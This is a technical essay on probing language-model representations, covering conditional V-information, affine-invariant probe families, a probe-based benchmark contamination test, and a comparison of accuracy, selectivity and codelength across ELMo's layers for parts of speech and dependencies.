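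A ceiling helps because gains in bits are hard to compare across properties. RoBERTa's largest conditional gain in the table is 0.873 bits for dependency labels, almost four times the 0.226 bits for parts of speech. But the word vectors left 1.466 bits of uncertainty about dependency labels and only 0.335 about parts of speech, of which layer 4 removed about 60% and 67%, respectively. Complete certainty is probably unattainable, since annotators make mistakes and some sentences are ambiguous, so both percentages understate how close RoBERTa came to the true ceiling.

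A weak baseline can change a study's conclusion. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trains probes on a model's vector for the last token of a prompt to predict which ingredients the model will avoid in a dish. Always guessing the most common answer is right 65.0% of the time, and every probe does better than that. But the model avoids some ingredients more often than others, so guessing the most common answer for each ingredient is right 77.4% of the time. The probes beat this second baseline only modestly, and only in some layers. The ingredient plays the same role as the word type in part-of-speech tagging.

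The result of conditional probing also depends on which input is the baseline. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) adds the probability that a model gives a sentence to a probe that already receives the model's internal vectors. This did not consistently improve the probe across models or datasets, so the probability adds little beyond the vectors. That is unsurprising, because other probes could recover much of the probability from the vectors. To measure how much the vectors add beyond the probability, the experimenter would have to use the probability as the baseline and add the vectors.

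### The probe family as a hypothesis

Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't recommend a particular V. They treat the choice as a hypothesis about the form in which a network makes a property available, and they think researchers should justify it on grounds outside the theory of V-information. One of their examples is a 2019 proposal by Hewitt and Manning that the distance between two words in a syntax tree corresponds to the squared distance between their vectors after a linear transformation. If a probe of this form succeeds, the researcher learns that the vectors contain syntax and also learns something about how they are arranged.

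The choice of V can decide whether the conditional score is zero. Suppose there are two tags, and 90% of tokens have their word's usual tag. The baseline gives the usual tag as +1 or −1, with both equally common. The representation gives +1 if the token has its usual tag and −1 if it doesn't, independently of which tag is usual. Multiplying the two numbers gives the correct tag. A quadratic probe can multiply them and gains all 0.469 bits that the baseline left uncertain, while a linear probe can't and gains nothing.

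A larger family can also lower the conditional score. If the baseline contains the whole sentence, a more powerful probe may work out from it what the encoder computed, so the representation adds less. A larger V lowers both V-entropies in the definition, and their difference can move in either direction. The score for a small family is therefore not a lower bound on the score for a larger one.

### Probe families that survive a change of coordinates

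Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, want a stricter basis for choosing the family. They consider two language models that give the same scores to every possible next word on every input. Because their outputs are identical, a property that a probe can read from one model should also be readable from the other. Yet their internal vectors may be quite different.

At the end of the network, a matrix Λ turns the final vector h into a list of output scores, Λh. If the second model uses h′ and Λ′, identical scores mean that

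Λ′h′ = Λh

for every input. Lee and Kondor assume that the final vectors span the whole space and that neither matrix discards any direction. The scores then determine each model's vector, so one can calculate h′ from h with a fixed invertible matrix. If the output layer also adds constants, the vectors may be shifted as well. An invertible matrix followed by a shift is an invertible affine transformation, and Lee and Kondor conclude that a good probe family should be stable under all such transformations. If a probe in the family can read a property from h, another probe in the same family should assign identical scores from h′.

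They add a second condition, that the probe must be shallow. They call a probe family shallow if its score functions form a finite-dimensional linear space, so each is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list. Apart from the trivial family that always gives zero, only polynomials up to some chosen degree satisfy both conditions. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates.

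In one experiment, mathematically converting a full quadratic probe to new coordinates changed its scores by at most about 10⁻¹¹. Another probe, restricted to 50 selected products of coordinates, did far worse than always predicting the average when it kept the same selection after the change. A researcher using such a restricted probe could find a property in one model and miss it in another that behaves identically.

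The theorem gives less support for excluding multilayer probes than it may seem. A multilayer probe with a trainable first layer can absorb any affine change into that layer's weights, so the family of such probes is stable under these changes. It fails only the second condition, because adding two networks of a given width generally produces a wider network. That condition formalizes the familiar preference for simple probes and does not follow from the behaviour of equivalent models.

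Stability is more useful for checking how researchers restrict a probe. A limit on the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix is stable under a change of coordinates, but a limit on the size of its weights is not, as the example of vectors multiplied by ten showed. Hewitt and Manning's squared distances are also stable, since they are quadratic and their linear transformation can absorb the change. A researcher can therefore choose a family of probes as a hypothesis and still check whether a positive result depends on the coordinates.

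The argument does not determine which degree to use. Lee and Kondor tested subject–verb agreement in Pythia models. They gave their probes 60 scores that simpler linear probes had assigned to a subject and a verb. On the 410-million-parameter model, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.755, and a restricted quadratic probe, built around a single product of two weighted sums, reached 0.955. The full quadratic probe includes the restricted one as a special case but reached 0.872, because it overfitted its training data. A larger family always has at least as much V-information about a property, but with limited data the smaller one can give a better estimate.

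Lee and Kondor prove the symmetry only for the vectors that the output layer receives. They acknowledge that middle layers may have different symmetries and may allow other probe families. In those layers, a nonlinear function often acts on each coordinate separately, which can make individual coordinates meaningful. The theorem is therefore not an argument for or against using linear probes on RoBERTa's middle layers.

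### Testing for leaked test questions

*Excess Separability* (Florian Braun, August 2026) applies the question behind conditional probing to benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. Braun trains a linear probe to separate suspect questions from reference questions that the model should not have seen. The probe may succeed because training on the suspect questions changed how the model represents them, or only because the two sets differ in topic and style. Braun therefore asks what information the model's internal vectors contain beyond the text's surface features.

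The baseline is a strong classifier that receives averaged input word vectors, short character sequences, and statistics such as length and punctuation. It also receives the probabilities that a separate model, not trained on the suspect text, assigns to each question. Braun subtracts this classifier's accuracy from the probe's and never gives the representation and the surface features to the same probe, so the method is baselined probing rather than conditional probing.

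Simulations showed that the size of this difference is not a usable test. Braun generated data with no contamination, in which the two sets differed only on the surface, and set the test to give a false alarm about 5% of the time. The false alarm rate was 3% with 96 surface features but 98.8% with 1,200. With more features to learn from the same few hundred questions, the surface classifier's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%. Subtracting this lower score made the internal vectors look more informative, even though the probe had not improved.

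Joining the vectors and surface features would be closer to Hewitt and colleagues' method, but it might not solve the problem. If the vectors contain the same surface differences in a form that is easier to learn, adding them could still improve the probe when there is no contamination. Conditional V-information would exclude this improvement if the best probe in V could get the same information from the surface features alone. The estimate includes it because the experimenter has too few questions to find that probe.

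Braun tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The test adds up the layers' scores with weights that sum to zero, so a baseline that is the same for every layer cancels out. Surface differences can also be easier to read in some layers than in others. To correct for this, Braun splits the reference questions, none of which the model has seen, into two groups, uses them to measure the pattern across layers, and subtracts it.

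On real models, the surface classifier separated the two halves of WikiMIA, a benchmark that compares older and newer Wikipedia text, with about 86% accuracy, so Braun drew no conclusion from that dataset. Four tests compared text that Pythia had been trained on with similar text that it had not, and found no sign of recognition. Another four used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions, repeated 7 or 50 times. One of these tests seemed significant (p = 0.0075), but it used the questions repeated 7 times, and the questions repeated 50 times gave no significant result. The p-value also treated the subtracted pattern as exact. When Braun accounted for that pattern's variation between random splits, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and none of the tests detected contamination.

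## What each measure says about the same ELMo layers

Researchers have applied most of these measures to ELMo, so we can compare their results on whether layer one or layer two better represents parts of speech, and whether either does better than an untrained encoder. ELMo computes three vectors for every word. Layer zero is built from the word's letters, without context, and layers one and two are the outputs of its two bidirectional LSTMs. Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from layer one than from layer two, which suggests that layer one represents them better.

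### Scores for parts of speech

In the table, accuracy and selectivity (accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on tags assigned at random to each word type) come from Hewitt and Liang. The codelengths come from Voita and Titov and count the bits needed to send the labels, including the bits that learning the probe adds. The V-information comes from Hewitt and colleagues and counts only what a linear probe can use. The untrained network is a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) with random weights that takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The rows differ in data, probe and unit, so only the order within a row is meaningful.

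| Measure | Untrained BiLSTM | Layer one | Layer two | Favours | Probe and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 96.3 | 97.2 | 96.6 | One | Linear; Penn Treebank, development set |
| Selectivity, points | 20.6 | 26.0 | 31.4 | Two | Linear; Penn Treebank, development set |
| Codelength, real tags, kilobits (lower is better) | – | 96 | 115 | One | Two hidden layers; Penn Treebank, training set |
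| Codelength, random tags, kilobits | – | 515 | 717 | – | Two hidden layers; Penn Treebank, training set |
| V-information, baselined, bits | – | 0.20 | 0.16 | One | Linear; OntoNotes, 17 coarse tags |
| V-information, conditional, bits | – | 0.22 | 0.20 | One | Linear; OntoNotes, 17 coarse tags |

Only selectivity favours layer two. If Pimentel and colleagues' assumption that every vector is unique holds for both layers and the untrained network, mutual information would be the same for all three.

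### How word identity changes the ranking

Layer two's selectivity is 5.4 points higher than layer one's, although its accuracy is 0.6 points lower. This advantage comes entirely from the control task, where the linear probe scored 71.2% with layer one and 65.2% with layer two. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer one because it is closer to the word vectors. Identifying the word helps a probe predict the real tags, but it helps more with the control task's random tags, which only the word's identity predicts. Easier identification would therefore raise layer one's accuracy and lower its selectivity.

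The codelengths support this explanation. Random tags took only 302 kilobits to send with layer zero, so memorizing them gets harder with each layer. Comparing with the control task also changes the ranking in Voita and Titov's codelengths, as it does with accuracy. Layer one is ahead on the real tags alone, but layer two is ahead when we subtract the real codelength from the random one, with a difference of 602 kilobits compared to 419 for layer one.

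A layer can therefore also become more selective without representing parts of speech any better. Suppose a change to layer two made each word's identity harder to recover and changed nothing else. Probes would do much worse on random tags and slightly worse on real ones, so selectivity would rise. Hewitt and Liang offer word identity as another possible reason for layer one's higher accuracy, but they leave the question open and do not conclude that layer two is better.

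Conditional probing is a more direct test, because a probe that also receives layer zero no longer depends on the layer under study for the word's identity. When Hewitt and colleagues added layer zero, uncertainty about coarse tags fell by 0.04 bits for layer two but only 0.02 for layer one. This cut layer one's lead over layer two from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. On more detailed English tags, the lead shrank from 0.04 to 0.01. They conclude that layer one still has more usable information, but by a much smaller margin.

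Even the remaining lead on the detailed tags is small enough that it could be due to error. For sentiment, layer one had a conditional gain of 0.17 bits and a baselined gain of 0.18, although an extra input should never lower the gain. The smaller gap also may not be due to word identity alone. ELMo builds layer zero from letters, so that layer probably makes endings such as "-ly" easy to read too.

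### How secure layer one's lead is

Layer one's lead in accuracy depends on the probe. It was 0.6 points with a linear probe and 0.3 points with one hidden layer. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues expect a very simple probe to use little beyond a word's identity, which would explain why the linear probe gains more from layer one. Voita and Titov found that, with two hidden layers, which layer scored higher could depend on the probe's random starting weights. In one run, the probe scored 97.48% on layer one and 97.31% on layer two. In another, it scored 97.38% on layer one and 97.48% on layer two. Codelength clearly separated the layers in all five runs, and it was shorter for layer one with each of the ten probes they tried.

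Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, repeated the part-of-speech task with the same type of probe and varied the number of labelled examples. With 474,838 examples, the codelength for layer two was 24% longer than for layer one, close to the 20% in Voita and Titov's experiment. They also propose a surplus codelength, which counts only the loss above a target ε that the researcher chooses:

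S = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε),

where L(n) is the probe's expected loss after n examples. Unlike ordinary codelength, this sum stops growing once the probe reaches the target. With a target of 0.1, the surplus was about 2.6 times as large for layer two as for layer one. The probe needed 237,967 examples to reach the target on layer one, but the entire dataset on layer two. These ratios depend heavily on the target, because the final losses were 0.08 and 0.09. A slightly stricter target could have been out of layer two's reach.

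With only 461 examples, layer zero had the shortest codelength, and the codelengths for layers one and two differed by less than 1%. Layer zero's final loss was almost the same as layer one's (0.75 and 0.74), so its advantage came from the earliest examples, when a probe has seen too few to use context. A researcher with a dataset this small would have concluded that ELMo's contextual layers make parts of speech harder to learn.

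Layer one also does better than layer two without a supervised probe. *Bridging Pre-trained Language Models and Hand-crafted Features for Unsupervised POS Tagging* (2022) uses ELMo in a tagger that learns to group words without seeing their correct tags. The tagger cannot have memorized tags it never saw, although word identity may still have helped it form the groups. Both contextual layers beat layer zero, and using them together worked best, so there may be no need to choose between them when building a tagger.

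It is less clear whether training caused the difference between the layers. Zhang and Bowman found a similar order among the layers of an untrained LSTM and attributed it to the architecture. Voita and Titov found no difference between the layers of a randomly initialized ELMo on OntoNotes, and attributed the differences in the trained model to its training objective. Zhang and Bowman used small random numbers as weights, while Voita and Titov used random orthonormal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without shrinking it, so less information may be lost between the layers of their model.

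### Layer two and the untrained network

With a linear probe, layer two beat the untrained BiLSTM by only 0.3 points of accuracy. With a probe that had one hidden layer, layer two scored 97.0% and the untrained BiLSTM 97.1%, a difference of about 40 words in the development set. Someone looking only at accuracy might conclude that layer two encodes nothing about parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang argue that the two scores are similar for different reasons. On the control task, the linear probe scored 75.7% with the untrained network and 65.2% with layer two, so it memorized words' tags more easily from the untrained vectors. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relies on word identity, while the probe on layer two must rely on properties that emerged in training.

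Pimentel and colleagues think the near tie shows that the probe was too weak, and that a researcher needs a more complex one to avoid misjudging what the model has learned. They add that a difference between linear probes shows only that information may be more accessible in one representation, not that the other lacks it.

However, Pimentel and colleagues describe the baseline as ELMo's "word type" vectors, or layer zero, when it is actually an untrained contextual network. Word-type vectors lack context, so a better probe should show that layer two holds more information than they do. Voita and Titov's probes did show this, scoring 3.3 to 3.6 points higher on layer two than on layer zero at every probe size they tried. But an untrained BiLSTM does pass on context. If its vectors and layer two's both distinguish all sentences, Pimentel and colleagues' proof implies that perfect probes would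 do equally well on them. A stronger probe should then bring the two scores closer together, and adding a hidden layer did remove layer two's small lead.

Hewitt and Liang's explanation is more plausible, but they overstate it when they write that probes on layer two are "unable to rely on word identity features" like those on the untrained network. The linear probe on layer two still learned the random tag for nearly two thirds of the words, and the probe with one hidden layer reached 88.2%. These scores also measure only what a probe can memorize, not what it used on the real task. An experimenter could test the explanation by running the probes on words absent from their training data. If Hewitt and Liang are right, accuracy should fall more on the untrained network than on layer two.

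The near tie may be specific to their set-up. Voita and Titov used OntoNotes, a different probe and a version of ELMo trained on other text, and measured 97.5% accuracy for layer two and 95.7% for the random version. The online codelength was 216 kilobits for layer two and 294 for the random version. The variational codelengths were much closer, at 252 and 273 kilobits, so the size of layer two's lead varies even between measures of the same type.

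### Dependency edges

The measures differ less on dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network, 89.7% on layer one and 84.5% on layer two, with selectivities of −4.3, 6.7 and 6.2. Both trained layers are clearly ahead of the untrained network on both measures. Layer one is also ahead of layer two on both, though by only 0.5 points of selectivity. These figures contradict Hewitt and Liang's statement that layer two was more selective with all their probes.

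The probe with one hidden layer had accuracies of 86.5%, 92.5% and 89.5% and selectivities of −9.0, −1.0 and 1.4, so selectivity again favours layer two. The result differs slightly from the bilinear probe's because the two probes lost different amounts of accuracy from layer one to layer two. The bilinear probe lost 5.2 points on the real task and 4.7 on the control task, while the probe with one hidden layer lost 3.0 and 5.4.

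Poorer access to word identity probably explains less of layer two's disadvantage here, since finding a word's parent depends much more on the rest of the sentence. None of these studies applied conditional probing to the edges, but Hewitt and colleagues applied it to dependency labels. Layer one's lead on the labels shrank only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits when the probe received the word vectors. Voita and Titov's online codelengths for dependency labels are also shorter for layer one, at 74 kilobits against 82 for layer two.

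### Which disagreements more measurements could settle

Repeated runs with error margins, which Hewitt and colleagues do not report for ELMo, could settle how much of layer one's lead on parts of speech remains once the probe has the word vectors. Testing the same network with both kinds of random weights could also show whether the lead comes from training or from the architecture. Conditional probing on the untrained BiLSTM would show how much context a random network adds to the word vectors and how much more ELMo's training contributes.

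The disagreement between accuracy and selectivity is different, because both rankings come from the same probes and nobody disputes the numbers. An engineer who wants the best tags from a linear classifier should prefer layer one, even if its advantage comes from word identity. A researcher who asks what ELMo's contextual layers add to its word vectors should use the conditional scores, which are almost equal for the two layers. Selectivity indicates how easily a probe could have reached its score by memorizing words. On parts of speech, memorizing is harder with layer two, so its 96.6% accuracy is somewhat better evidence of what ELMo learned than layer one's 97.2%, though this doesn't mean that layer two represents parts of speech better.
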